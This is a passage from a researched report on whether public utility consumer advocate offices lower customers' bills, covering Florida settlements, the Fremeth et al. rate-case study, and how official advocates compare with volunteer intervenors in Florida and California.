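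In exchange, customers lose some openness, because the parties negotiate in private and the public cannot see what the office gave up or why. An office that signs an agreement also stops pressing its objections, and the commission may never hear its witnesses cross-examined.

The most detailed figures come from Florida's Office of Public Counsel. In his study of its settlements, *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (2006), the economist Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, examined 233 decisions on the revenues of electricity, gas and telephone companies between 1976 and 2002. The office had about 15 staff and a budget of $2.5 million, while the commission had 386 staff positions and $27 million.

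| Type of case | Cases | Settled with the office | Result with a settlement | Result without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a company's earnings | 93 | 29 (31%) | Average cut of $49.6 million | Average cut of $6.7 million |
| Company's request, usually for an increase | 82 | 6 (7%) | 34.7% of the request allowed | 52.2% of the request allowed |
| Minor case | 58 | 1 (2%) | No immediate cut | Average cut of $5.0 million where there was one |

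The commission usually started the earnings reviews, sometimes at the office's request, when it suspected that a company was making too much money. Fewer than a third of these reviews ended in a settlement with the office, but those settlements produced $1.44 billion of the $1.87 billion in total cuts, or 77 per cent. Littlechild counted a one-off refund at a quarter of its value, because a permanent cut would typically last about four years before the next review.

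The office settled less often over time, but for more money. It settled 16 earnings reviews between 1976 and 1986, for an average cut of $10.0 million, and 13 between 1987 and 2002, for an average of $98.3 million. The commission almost always approved what the office and the company had agreed. Littlechild found one exception, a refund by a telephone company in 1989, which the commission approved after the parties revised it.

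These figures do not prove that settlements caused the larger cuts. A company and an advocate both look good when they announce a big rate cut together, but an advocate gains little from publicly backing an increase. For that reason, Littlechild expected the office to settle the cases with large cuts, so some of those cuts might have happened anyway. The six company requests the office settled were small, averaging $8.1 million compared with $60.4 million for the others, and it may have chosen those in which the company's case was weakest. The cases without a settlement also include some that the office never contested. Littlechild still thought the cuts would have been smaller or slower without settlements.

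In a 1988 case, the office and Southern Bell, a telephone company, tried to settle but failed. The commission then ordered cuts worth about $290 million on Littlechild's measure, by far the largest in its history at the time. This case alone raises the average cut in earnings reviews that did not settle with the office from about $2.2 million to $6.7 million. The ruling may have helped the office in later negotiations, since other companies could see what a failed settlement might cost them.

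Settlements can also favour the present over the future. *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation*, which also used Florida data, estimated that both the advocate and the company cared more about the immediate change in rates than about later prices and revenue. An advocate with that preference might accept terms that cost customers more in later years in exchange for a rate cut it can announce now.

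### A settlement without the advocate

An office has more bargaining power if the utility needs its signature, and in Florida the utility doesn't need it. Florida Power & Light serves about six million customer accounts, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Petition for rate increase by Florida Power & Light Company* (2026). In February 2025 the company asked for rate increases worth $9.8 billion over four years. Ritchie (2025) reported in *Florida's public counsel challenges FPL's $2.6B rate hike request* that in June the Office of Public Counsel told the commission the company should get only about $105 million of it.

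The hearing was due to start on Monday, 11 August. On the Friday before, the company announced a settlement in principle with parties including associations of large industrial customers and retailers, Walmart, petrol station chains, electric car charging companies, federal agencies and a clean energy group. The Office of Public Counsel and four volunteer groups refused to sign. The Public Counsel, Walt Trierweiler, called the signatories "a minority coalition of very large customers" that wanted benefits for themselves (Ritchie, 2025, *Watchdog says Florida utility settlement benefits special interests*).

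The office and its allies proposed a settlement of their own. The commission dismissed it, and in September they asked the commissioners to reconsider, according to WUWF's *Foes of FPL settlement seek another look* (2025). The commission still held a full hearing in October, spending nine days on the company's original request and its settlement together, and admitted 862 exhibits and testimony from 52 witnesses. In a memo on what the Supreme Court's earlier rulings required, its staff then advised the commissioners that the discussion of the settlement should consider the parties' competing arguments and explain how the evidence led to the decision (Florida Public Service Commission, 2025).

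On 20 November 2025 the commissioners unanimously approved the settlement. Commissioner Gary Clark called it a "balanced resolution" with reasonable effects on every class of customer, according to Central Florida Public Media's *PSC OKs FPL deal that increases base rate in parts of Florida* (2025). The settlement runs from 2026 to 2029 and starts with an increase of $945 million in 2026. According to Florida Power & Light's post-hearing brief, it sets the return on equity at 10.95 per cent, more than a percentage point above the recent national average of 9.84 per cent. *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement* (Ritchie, 2025) puts the four-year total at $6.9 billion, although opponents have put it at $8.9 billion.

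On the first of those totals, customers will pay about 30 per cent less than the company requested. Its parent, NextEra Energy, claimed the same reduction in *FPL's proposed rate settlement agreement would keep Northwest Florida bills roughly flat* (2025). The office may have caused some of that reduction, because it had filed its evidence two months before the settlement and the company had to consider how the commissioners might respond to that evidence. But the company may also have asked for more than it expected to get, and the office had no part in deciding how the signatories divided the benefits.

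The settlement also weakened the commission's duty to respond to evidence. When Florida's commission approves a settlement, it must discuss the major elements and explain why the settlement as a whole serves the public interest, but it need not resolve every dispute. The company had originally used a model of the risk of power shortages to justify new solar plants and batteries. Three of the volunteer groups devoted 70 pages of their brief to attacking that model. In an order attached to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Notice of Administrative Appeal* (2026), the commissioners replied that the settlement did not depend on the model, so they had not overlooked anything. They approved the plants and batteries without deciding whether the model was sound.

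The commissioners made that reply in April 2026, after the office and its allies had asked them to reconsider. They conceded one mistake in their final order, which had stated that no party filed testimony on the company's energy-saving record when one of the groups' witnesses had, but they did not withdraw their approval of the settlement. Williams (2026) reported in *Florida Public Service Commission says it won't reconsider FPL rate hike case* that the three commissioners who voted were unanimous.

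The Office of Public Counsel is willing to settle in some cases. It signed the company's 2021 settlement, according to CBS News, and left volunteer groups to bring the appeals that followed. In July 2026, while it was fighting the new rates, it reached an agreement with the company on the cost of repairs after three hurricanes. T&D World's *Florida regulators approve final FPL storm recovery costs for 2024 hurricanes* reports that the company will recover about $1.125 billion, down from an earlier estimate of $1.2 billion.

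The watchdog group Integrity Florida (2020) proposed that when a public advocate's office has joined a case, no settlement should go ahead without its agreement. This would stop companies from bypassing the office and settling with customers directly. But the office could also veto agreements those customers wanted, and force a full hearing even when its own case was weak.

The Office of Public Counsel filed its appeal in February 2026, according to Legal Newsline. Carroll (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Fla. agency asks Supreme Court to overturn FPL rate hike*, that the office had asked the justices to reverse the commission's approval of the increase. The office argues that business interests protected themselves and left households and small firms with higher bills, according to Meszaros (2026), in *Florida consumer advocate challenges FPL's historic $7 billion rate hike*. To win under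 the standard the court applied in 2025, the office has to show that the commission lacked evidence for its findings, exceeded its powers or failed to explain its decision, not just that the rates are too high.

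## Do public advocates lower what customers pay?

Public advocates probably do lower what customers pay, though by much less than their own reports suggest. According to the best evidence, they save an average household $6 to $10 a year by reducing utility profits. The same research found a larger saving for households, $42 a year, from shifting costs onto businesses, but that figure is much less certain.

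### The largest study

Fremeth and colleagues collected all 1,349 major rate cases that American electric utilities completed between 1980 and 2007. A case counted as major if the utility asked for at least $5 million or the decision changed its rates by at least $3 million. The cases involved 186 utilities, which on average had a case every 3.6 years and asked for $76 million. In 1,095 cases the commission specified an allowed return on equity, which averaged 13.5 per cent because interest rates were much higher than they are now.

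The researchers examined whether an office changes how often rate cases happen, how much profit the commission allows, and how it divides the bill between households and businesses. Their models adjusted for other likely influences, including fuel costs, interest rates, the commission's staff and experience, and the party in power. They also compared each state with itself over time, so that permanent differences between states would not be mistaken for the effect of an office. With this method, only states that created an office between 1980 and 2007 provide direct evidence of its effect, because the others either had one throughout the period or never had one.

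### Why the filed cases mislead

Utilities decide when to file most rate cases, so the cases on record are not a fair sample. Suppose two utilities file in a state without a public advocate office. One has good evidence and is allowed a return of 11 per cent, and the other has poor evidence and is allowed 10 per cent, so the average is 10.5 per cent. The state then creates an office that can persuade the commission to take 0.6 points off either award. The first utility still files and gets 10.4 per cent. The second expects only 9.4 per cent and does not file. A researcher who compares the filed cases sees the average fall from 10.5 to 10.4 per cent and concludes that the office lowers awards by 0.1 points, when the true effect is 0.6.

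Fremeth and colleagues dealt with this by using a two-stage method named after the economist James Heckman. The first stage estimates how likely each utility was to have a rate case in each year, whether or not it had one:

**Chance of a rate case = Φ(*a* × advocate + other influences)**

Here "advocate" is 1 if the state has an office and 0 if it does not, and Φ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The second stage uses only the cases that took place:

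**Allowed return on equity = *b* × advocate + other influences + *c* × λ**

The extra term, λ, comes from the first stage and is larger for cases that were less likely to happen. If *c* is positive, utilities that filed despite being unlikely to do so tended to have stronger grounds than the model's other terms capture. The estimate of *c* was about 1.05, which fits the example of the two utilities.

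The method works best with a variable that affects whether a utility files a case but not what the commission then decides. Fremeth and colleagues used the changes in fuel costs and interest rates since the utility's last case. The change in fuel costs predicted almost nothing about whether a utility would file, so the method relies almost entirely on the change in interest rates. That is a little worrying, because a commission that adjusts returns gradually from its previous award might well consider how far interest rates have moved since then.

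Without the correction, allowed returns were 0.33 points lower in states with an office. With it, the gap is 0.45 points for a utility of average market share. The effect on any given utility is larger. The published coefficients imply that an office lowers the return a commission would allow that utility by about 0.78 points, but that the cases utilities still file are stronger, which offsets roughly 0.34 points. The remaining 0.44 is close to the published estimate, and it is the part that matters for bills because only filed cases set rates.

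### What half a point is worth

In 2007 the average utility in the study had $1.75 billion of shareholders' capital, $215 million of operating income and $1.395 billion of revenue. The saving follows from these figures:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower profit | 0.45% × $1.75 billion | $7.9 million a year |
| As a share of operating income | $7.9 million ÷ $215 million | 3.7% |
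| As a share of revenue | $7.9 million ÷ $1.395 billion | 0.56% |
| Average household bill | 11,186 kWh × 10.2 cents | $1,141 a year |
| Saving per household | 0.56% × $1,141 | About $6.40 a year |

Fremeth and colleagues give the last figure as $6.12, but their published averages give about $6.40. They also leave out income tax, which matters more. At the 35 per cent federal rate of 2007, a $7.9 million cut in profit would save customers about $12 million, and the average household nearly $10.

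The study also found that a utility was 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate case in a given year if its state had an office. Rate cases occurred in about 28 per cent of utility-years, so this is a big difference. It implies a case roughly every four and a half years with an office and every two years and nine months without one. For a utility with about 55 per cent of its state's electricity sales, the gap was 23 points, which suggests that large companies expect the closest scrutiny.

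This deterrent could save customers more than the lower return does. If a commission would have granted half of an average $76 million request, delaying that request by a year saves customers $38 million, almost five times what the lower return saves them in a year ($7.9 million). But a utility that waits may ask for more when it does file. Delay also hurts customers when costs are falling, because they keep paying rates based on the old costs and the old allowed return. Interest rates fell for most of the period after the mid-1980s, so some of the cases that utilities didn't file might have lowered rates. Fremeth and colleagues did not estimate the net effect on bills.

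Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, give reason to take that possibility seriously. They also found that utilities time their rate cases strategically, so allowed returns rise quickly when the cost of capital goes up and fall slowly when it comes down. An office that mainly discourages utilities from filing does nothing about the slow fall. To address that, it would have to get the commission to open a case, which offices rarely manage.

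### How far to trust the estimate

The statistical margin of error puts the effect on the return on equity between 0.25 and 0.65 points, but the real uncertainty is wider. Although Fremeth and colleagues allowed for similarities among each utility's cases, all the utilities in a state get their advocate at the same time, so 186 utilities provide far fewer than 186 separate tests.

By the study's dates, 17 states created an office between 1980 and 2007, 13 of them by 1984. For those 13, the data cover at most four years before the office existed, when interest rates were exceptionally high. The model adjusts for interest rates, but its tables show no separate adjustment for each year. Anything else that lowered allowed returns nationwide after the early 1980s could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the offices.

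The model also estimates that elected commissions allow returns 2.6 points lower than appointed ones do, which is hard to believe because the standard deviation across all the cases is only 2.0 points. Few states change how they choose commissioners, so a handful of unusual ones could produce this estimate. The model's estimate for advocates calls for some caution for the same reason, though the problem should be milder there because more states created an advocate.

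Some of the study's dates for when states created their offices are also doubtful. It lists Maryland under 1976, although the state's People's Counsel dates from 1924. That error doesn't affect the result, because Maryland had an office throughout the study period on either date, but errors that fall inside the period do matter. The study dates Indiana's office to 1981, some 40 years later than other histories do. It dates New Hampshire's law to 1981, while Holburn and Vanden Bergh date it to 1987, and it omits Oregon's 1985 law. It lists California under 1996, but Stein cites a 1992 article describing how the state's commission had already separated its ratepayer advocates from the rest of its staff. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller rather than create a false one, so the true figure may be higher than 0.45.

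The "advocate" variable also records only whether a statute exists. An office that hired three experts and contested a case for a year counts the same as one that never took part. If offices took part in half of the cases and made no difference to the rest, the effect of taking part would be about 0.9 points, twice the published average. Fremeth and colleagues suggest that future researchers record who appeared in each case. Until someone does, the estimate reflects only the presence of an office in the state, and can't show how much of the benefit comes from the office's evidence.

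### The ombudsman test

The most serious doubt is whether the office caused the lower returns. A state that turns against its utilities might create an office and also appoint tougher commissioners, who would lower returns even if the office achieved nothing.

Fremeth and colleagues tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, something that makes an office more likely but has no other connection with the return on equity. If returns are lower where the instrument predicts an office, the office is probably responsible. They used the presence of a state ombudsman as the instrument. Twenty states have one, and most date from the 1970s and 1980s. With this instrument, the estimated effect rises from 0.45 to 0.83 points.

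I don't think ombudsmen work as an instrument, though the choice is ingenious. They don't intervene in rate cases, so they have no direct influence on the return on equity. But Fremeth and colleagues expect ombudsmen and advocates to appear in the same states because both reflect "pro-consumer policy sentiment", and that sentiment might also produce tougher commissioners. Their results suggest that public feeling matters. Where Sierra Club membership was one standard deviation above average, allowed returns were 0.37 points lower, almost as large a gap as the one they attribute to an advocate. Because the instrument tracks this sentiment, it cannot remove any bias the sentiment causes, and using it may be why the estimate went up.

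### Who pays for the $42?

The larger household saving comes from how commissions divide costs among customers. In the average utility's area, households paid 1.38 times as much per kilowatt-hour as businesses. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that an advocate lowers this ratio by 0.12 and saves the average household $42 a year, or 3.6 per cent of its bill.

The households' saving comes from other customers, not from the utility. In 2007 households paid 10.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and other customers paid 6.8 cents, a ratio of 1.5. If the ratio had been 1.62 without an advocate and the utility had collected the same total, households would have paid 10.63 cents and other customers 6.56 cents. This calculation assumes that households bought 36 per cent of the power, the average in the study's data. On these assumptions the advocate saves a household about $48 a year, somewhat more than the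 published figure, and raises the price for other customers by almost 4 per cent.

The evidence for this shift is thin. Data on it begin in 1990, and only three states created an office between then and 2007: Tennessee in 1994, California in 1996 and Wyoming in 2003. California and Wyoming already had officials doing similar work, so Tennessee's law is the only one that may have created an advocate where none existed. Fremeth and colleagues urge caution because there were only three states. The margin of error is also wide, from about $4 to $80 a year when converted to dollars at their rate.

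The paper's check with the ombudsman instrument seems to contain an arithmetic error. With the instrument, the reported effect is much larger, a fall of 0.44 in the ratio. The published coefficients are −0.451 for having an advocate and +0.007 for each percentage point of the utility's sales that goes to businesses. Businesses account for 63.9 per cent of sales at the average utility, so the second term adds about 0.447 and almost exactly cancels the first. Adding 0.007 once, instead of 63.9 times, gives the published 0.44. The corrected estimate shows no visible benefit to households at the average utility.

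An office's mandate doesn't guarantee this benefit either. About half of the original laws required the advocate to represent industry as well, and an office that represents factories has little reason to shift costs onto them. Nearly every state now has an advocate, yet households have faced larger recent price increases than commercial and industrial customers, according to slides published by NASUCA (2026). The offices have not prevented this gap, but it might have been wider without them, so recent prices don't settle whether they help households.

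### Other estimates

An earlier working paper by two of the same economists, Holburn and Spiller's *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* (2002), studied electric rate cases from the 1980s. According to Holburn and Vanden Bergh's summary, it also found that an advocate lowered utilities' allowed rates of return, by 0.19 to 0.37 points, and that utilities facing one tended to postpone their cases. The paper gives the later study some support but is not an independent replication, since the later study covers the same decade.

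The two papers differ more on who benefits. According to Stein, the 2002 paper found that elected commissioners tilt rates in favour of households. The later study, which examined this question only from 1990 onwards, found that elected commissioners had no detectable effect on the balance of rates between households and businesses. The different years may explain the change. Alternatively, a few states may be enough to change the result, which would be another reason not to rely on the $42 figure.

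The evidence from telephone regulation is rougher. Teske's *After Divestiture* combines a nationwide analysis with case studies of eight states after the break-up of AT&T, the national telephone monopoly. Gormley, in *Alternative Perspectives on Intergovernmental Relations*, reports that Teske found official advocates effective on some telephone issues but not others. Gormley attributes this to commissioners picking and choosing among the advocates' arguments, "which is probably as it should be."

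Party politics also affected how telephone customers shared the costs. *State Government Actors Beyond the Regulators*, by Teske and Bhattacharya, reports Teske's finding that states with Republican legislatures were more likely to favour higher local rates and lower long-distance rates between 1984 and 1987. It also cites Cohen's finding that Democratic majorities brought larger subsidies from business customers to households. Democratic governments were also more likely to create advocates, so a comparison that ignored party control could easily credit the office with what the legislature did. Fremeth and colleagues adjust for party control, but only by measuring whether Democrats held the governorship and both chambers.

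No study has measured an advocate's full effect on the rate base. Fremeth and colleagues lacked the data to measure it and suspect their estimates are too low as a result. Holburn and Vanden Bergh cite a 1989 study by Woroch, which found that commissions excluded more of the cost of nuclear plants from rates when advocates were heavily involved in the negotiations.

Advocates may also save customers money indirectly, because a utility that earns less on each dollar of plant has less reason to build. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that a return on equity one percentage point higher goes with 2 to 4 per cent more capital. If the relationship also holds in reverse, a cut of 0.45 points would reduce the invented utility's $2 billion rate base by $18 million to $36 million. Customers would save $1.3 million to $2.7 million a year in returns on that plant, on top of the $4.5 million from the lower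 return on equity. However, some of the unbuilt plant might have been useful, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis were not studying advocates.

Florida's advocate won larger cuts in the cases it settled, but research described by Carnegie Mellon University found that settled cases tend to give utilities significantly higher returns than fully contested ones. Both findings can be true, because an advocate may concede a higher return on equity in exchange for a smaller rate base or a refund, and many settlements don't involve the advocate at all. According to the same research, returns also tend to be lower when regulators set them by formula, as they do in Canada and some American states, so an advocate isn't a state's only way to lower utility profits.

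### What the offices claim

Offices often report much larger savings than these studies do. Fremeth and colleagues quote the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which listed among its successes in 2011 returning $43 million in excessive earnings and $78 million in unjustified charges to one company's customers. Customers may well have received all of that money, but the figures don't show how much they would have received without the office, since the commission has its own staff and its own duty to keep rates reasonable.

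A common way to calculate savings is to subtract what the commission awarded from what the utility requested. This treats customers as if they would have paid the full request without an advocate's office, but utilities seldom get everything they ask for anyway. In the Commonwealth Edison case, the method would credit the Citizens Utility Board with the whole cut in the return on equity, although the commission's staff had recommended most of it.

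The method also credits the office with savings when a utility inflates its request. Suppose the invented utility would accept a return on equity of 9.5 per cent but, expecting a cut, asks for 9.8 per cent. If it gets 9.5, the office can announce a saving of $3 million a year, even though customers pay what the utility intended all along. On this measure, Florida Power & Light's latest settlement could count as a saving of $2.9 billion, although the state's advocate opposed it.

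Averages from the national study illustrate how much subtracting the award from the request can exaggerate an office's savings. If a commission grants half of a typical $76 million request, this method gives a saving of $38 million a year. The estimated effect of an advocate on the return on equity is worth $7.9 million, or about $12 million with tax. The true saving could be higher, because an office may also get wasteful costs excluded, but there is no evidence that the office accounts for the whole $38 million. A fairer baseline would be the staff's recommendation, or awards in similar cases that the office did not join.

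### Is an office worth its budget?

Even the modest estimates of savings are large compared with what an office costs. Lowering the return on equity of a single average utility by 0.11 points would save customers $2 million a year, the upper end of the average office budget in 2009. The low end of the 1980s estimates is a reduction of 0.19 points, and most states have more than one utility. A household saves an estimated $6 to $10 a year and pays roughly a dollar for the office, based on the 44 cents per resident that Murphy and Sevel reported in 2004.

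Ohio's early experience shows why the threshold is so low. Stein records that the state's utilities spent $4.9 million on rate cases in 1976 and won increases worth $665 million. The consumers' counsel then had a budget of about $2.25 million a year, which it could have covered by cutting those increases by a third of one per cent.

Shareholders lose every dollar that customers save through a lower return on equity, so these savings are not a gain for society as a whole. If commissions cut returns below what investors require, customers will eventually be left with worn-out equipment. That danger looks fairly remote at present, since Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that allowed returns on equity exceed several benchmarks for the cost of capital by a significant margin. An advocate can therefore probably push for lower returns without driving investors away.

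The saving also depends on the commission's duty to answer the evidence. Britain set up similar advocates with substantial resources and procedural rights, but Fremeth and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over there. British regulators face much weaker requirements to give reasons, so they can more easily leave an advocate's argument out of the decision.

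## How do official advocates compare with volunteer intervenors?

Public advocate offices often take part in rate cases alongside volunteer intervenors, such as antipoverty campaigns, environmental organisations and consumer groups. If volunteers did the job equally well, a state could save the cost of an office. The research is thin and mostly old, but it suggests that volunteers do best on questions that need little technical knowledge, while official advocates do best when customers all want the same result.

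### Complexity and conflict

Gormley (1983) reached that conclusion in *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, using data on 51 utility commissions and interviews with 284 advocates, utility executives and regulators in 12 states. Gormley thought that the questions before a commission differed a good deal in how technical and how divisive they were, and that these differences determined who could influence the answer. Scholars tended to assume that every question was both technical and divisive.

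An issue is technically complex if arguing about it takes knowledge of engineering, accounting or finance. It involves consumer conflict if a gain for some customers is a loss for others. Gormley's *Politics of public utility regulation*, a book on the same research, describes such conflicts between businesses and households, between consumer groups and environmentalists, and between people on low incomes and consumers as a whole. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of issue. The examples in this table are not Gormley's.

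| | Customers mostly agree | Customers are divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | How much warning a household gets before the company cuts off its power. *Both kinds of advocate should be effective.* | A discount for poor households that other customers pay for. *Volunteers should be effective.* |
| **Complex** | The allowed return on equity. *Official advocates should be effective.* | How to divide the cost of the network among homes, shops and factories. *Neither should be effective.* |

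Volunteers can seldom afford experts, so they struggle with complex issues. Most official advocates have to represent every customer, which makes it hard for them to deal with issues that divide customers. For example, an official advocate may prefer to say nothing about a discount for poor households, because the customers who would pay for it are also his clients. A group that represents only poor households can argue for the discount without that conflict.

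A Utah case shows the kind of issue that suits volunteers. Zimmerman recounts in *Utah State Coal. of Sr. Citizens v. UP & L* that in November 1979 several nonprofit groups representing elderly and low-income customers asked the state's commission to stop Utah Power and Light from disconnecting anyone during the winter. They also wanted permanent rules on winter disconnection for every utility in the state. A commissioner can understand the danger of an unheated house without hearing from a financial economist. But customers don't all have the same interest, because the company may recover unpaid winter bills from other customers.

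Gormley's statistical analysis of four issue areas supported both predictions. Volunteers were effective where technical complexity was low, and official advocates were effective where there was little conflict among consumers. The interviews were consistent with these results.

The analysis covered only 51 commissions, so it could detect only fairly large effects. Gormley also rated the activity of each state's volunteer groups, and of its official advocates, only as high or low. Local politics, rather than the groups themselves, may also explain the commissions' decisions. Voters who are angry about their bills may join consumer groups and also elect politicians who appoint sympathetic commissioners. The interviews help because regulators can say which arguments mattered, but regulators and advocates both have reasons to exaggerate how much the public's case counted.

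### What later studies found

Paul Teske's study of telephone regulation in the 1980s is the nearest thing to a second test. It found official advocates effective on some issues but found no evidence that volunteers were effective on any. Gormley later thought that a lack of data might explain this result.

The result is consistent with Gormley's table, because telephone cases after the break-up of AT&T were mostly complex. Commissions had to divide the cost of a shared network between local and long-distance calls, which is a hard subject for a group with no economist. Simple telephone issues would be a better test, since volunteers should have had some success on those if Gormley is right.

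Later researchers also had trouble identifying where volunteers were active. When Teske and Bhattacharya studied state telephone laws passed between 1982 and 1992, they measured the strength of consumer groups with Gormley's ratings from the late 1970s. Many volunteer groups don't last that long, so a highly rated state could have had no active group by the time its legislature voted. They used these ratings to measure conflict between business and consumer groups, and found that it had no detectable effect on how specific the laws were. Outdated ratings would tend to produce that result even if consumer groups had made a difference.

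The finding that official advocates shift costs from households to businesses is harder to reconcile with the table. Dividing costs among customers is among the most divisive issues in utility regulation, so on Gormley's account an official advocate should achieve little there. Fremeth and colleagues expected the opposite, because elected politicians usually appoint the advocate and households have the votes. But their estimate depends on only three states and is too weak to overturn Gormley's conclusion.

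Fremeth and colleagues' own figures also give Gormley some support. The published coefficients imply that an advocate lowers the ratio of household to business rates by about 0.12 where businesses buy 56 per cent of a utility's power, but by only about 0.08 where they buy 72 per cent. The effect is therefore weaker where the opposing customers are stronger, as one would expect if conflict hampers official advocates. Fremeth and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their text, but the signs of the coefficients don't support that reading.

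Each account may be right about a different type of office. About half of the original laws left industry out of the office's mandate, and an office set up that way can argue for moving costs onto factories without opposing its own clients. Gormley's prediction should therefore hold best for offices that represent everybody, including industry, but nobody has compared the two types on this.

### What each can do that the other can't

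A commission must admit an official advocate but may turn volunteers away. In California, however, volunteer groups could once challenge the commission's decisions in court when official advocates could not. The official advocates worked inside the commission and, as the state's Supreme Court noted in 1979, had no standing to bring such challenges. In *Citizens' Utility Boards*, a study from a public interest law centre in San Diego, Givens (1991) reports that lawyers worried the law would gradually come to favour utilities if only utilities had the means to appeal.

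Being admitted to a proceeding is of limited use without good evidence. Mann (1987) studied government agencies that intervene in regulation and found that the quality of their testimony mattered most. Testimony worked better when it approached a question as the regulators did, and worse when it attacked the utility's position without suggesting an alternative that commissioners could adopt.

Givens put the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses at up to $100,000 for a typical case in 1991, and found that it varied little with the size of the state or the utility. Good testimony is therefore particularly hard to fund for volunteers in small states, who have fewer people to ask for money. But official status doesn't guarantee good testimony. Mann found that some agencies had highly professional programmes while others lacked both resources and clear goals.

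Official advocates also tend to last longer, because they get a budget every year, even when the public isn't concerned about electricity prices. A volunteer group's income rises when bills are in the news and falls when the controversy fades or becomes too complicated to follow. When Givens wrote, major rate cases for a given company came only every three to five years, so a group could lose its members between cases, and many groups closed. An office that lasts can keep people who worked on a company's last case and know what the company promised in it.

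Volunteers have more freedom to choose whom they represent. According to *Putting the Public in Public Utilities Commissions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, groups representing poor households have helped to bring about payment plans linked to income, customer service rules and money for insulating low-income homes. Official advocates tend to focus on cases that affect the most people, so they can easily miss issues that matter a great deal to a few. Some try to compensate for this. Katz and Schneider, the former heads of two offices, describe facing conflicts between groups of residential customers and leaning towards those who had nobody else to speak for them.

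The same freedom lets in people with different aims. Ratepayer groups and environmental groups can take opposite sides when a plan to reduce carbon emissions would raise bills. Kenneth Costello, a critic of recent trends in utility regulation, complains that clean air campaigners, equipment vendors and others who aren't utility customers now crowd out the public interest in these cases. Even if one disagrees with him about climate policy, the volunteer groups that a commissioner hears from may not be representative of the public.

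Publicity is the volunteers' other strength. Givens considers the inability to organise ordinary customers perhaps the greatest handicap of official advocates. Many of them also may not lobby the legislature unless it asks them to testify. A volunteer group can fill a hearing room, telephone its members before a vote and embarrass a governor. This probably helps most on simple issues, such as whether customers can pay their bills, because a large turnout doesn't strengthen an argument about dividend growth.

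Neither kind of advocate is fully independent. Official advocates depend on the politicians who appoint them and approve their budgets. Volunteer groups depend on their members and donors, who may prefer a well-publicized campaign to a useful one. In some states, these groups also depend on the commission, which decides whether to pay their costs.

### The two side by side in California

California has a large public advocate office and a well-established volunteer intervenor, and they often appear in the same cases. The Public Advocates Office is part of the state's utility commission, although the governor appoints its director. By its own count, it took part in about 254 proceedings in 2022. The Utility Reform Network (TURN) is a nonprofit that the activist Sylvia Siegel started in her kitchen in 1972.

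Official advocates and volunteer intervenors both took part in a recent dispute over who should pay for the 2018 Woolsey Fire, which burned parts of Los Angeles and Ventura counties. Southern California Edison had paid billions of dollars to people who suffered losses and wanted to recover the money from its customers. According to CPUC (2025), the California Public Utilities Commission's decision in the case, the company asked for about $5.4 billion for claims and related costs and about $84 million for repairs to its equipment. The Public Advocates Office and TURN filed protests against the request on 12 November 2024, a day after a smaller group, the Wild Tree Foundation, filed its own.

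The office then split from TURN and negotiated a settlement with Edison, together with an association of large energy users and a group representing small businesses. E&E News' *Southern California Edison to recover $1.9B in Woolsey Fire costs* does not list TURN among the parties. The settlement lets Edison collect $1.9 billion for the claims and $71 million for the repairs, adding about $1.24 a month to bills. The commission approved it in December 2025.

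| | Edison's request | Settlement | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, legal costs and financing | $5.4 billion | $1.9 billion | 35% |
| Repairs to equipment | $84 million | $71 million | 85% |

The office has a signed agreement that leaves Edison's shareholders with about $3.5 billion of the cost of claims. TURN has no separate result, but its protest may still have helped, because Edison had to consider the risk of a full hearing, which would be greater against two experienced opponents than against one. Staying out of a settlement also doesn't prove that a group wanted a tougher one, since it may have had other cases to pay for.

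Volunteer intervenors are sometimes more willing to settle than official advocates. In Florida's 2025 case, volunteer intervenors, mostly representing businesses, reached a settlement with the company without the public advocate's office. Whether an advocate settles seems to depend more on whom it represents and what the company offers than on whether it is official.

TURN has clearer evidence of its influence in cases where it claims its costs, because California pays volunteers only if the commission finds that they made a "substantial contribution" to its decision. CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (July 2026) awarded TURN $64,190.63 of the $64,595.63 it claimed for its work on an Edison proposal about marketing access to the company's sites. Nearly 20 states authorise such payments, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Empowering Public Participation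 in Utility Decisions*, but California's come late. TURN's arrived two years and eight months after Edison filed its application. An organisation with savings can wait that long, but a neighbourhood group probably can't, and it also risks getting nothing if the commission decides its contribution was not substantial.

### Why nobody knows which is better

No study has assigned cases to official advocates or volunteers and compared the results. Both choose many of their cases, and they choose differently, so comparing their wins would be misleading.

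Suppose a commission hears 50 cases. A volunteer group joins the ten that look easiest to win and wins six of them. The public advocate office joins all 50 and wins 20, including seven of the group's ten. The group's success rate is 60 per cent and the office's is 40 per cent, yet the office did better in the ten cases they shared. Even the comparison of shared cases is unreliable, because the group's witnesses may have helped the office win its seven.

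The size of a cut doesn't show who caused it. In September 2025, California's commission allowed Edison $4.39 billion less than it requested for 2025 to 2028, according to CPUC (2025), a press release on the company's general rate case. Every party that opposed the request can cite that figure in its annual report.

Fremeth and colleagues compared states with and without a statutory advocate, and volunteers could appear in both. Their national estimate of 0.45 percentage points on the return on equity is therefore roughly what an office adds to whatever volunteers were already doing, rather than a direct comparison of the two. The estimate suggests that volunteers alone don't achieve everything an office can, at least on a technical issue that customers mostly agree on. But the researchers didn't record how active the volunteers were, and they counted Illinois's membership-based Citizens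 Utility Board as a statutory advocate.

Volunteers might do as well as officials on technical issues if they had the same funding, in which case a state could fund them instead of setting up an office. Or the office's legal powers might matter more than its budget. Existing studies can't separate the effects of funding and legal powers, because advocates with stronger powers usually have steadier funding too.

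### Citizens' utility boards

Several states have tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of advocate in a citizens' utility board, which has members, as a volunteer group does, and official authority to represent customers. Wisconsin passed the first law creating one in 1979. *The Citizens Utility Board Act* gives its purpose as "effective and democratic representation" of individual farmers and residential customers before regulators, the legislature and other public bodies.

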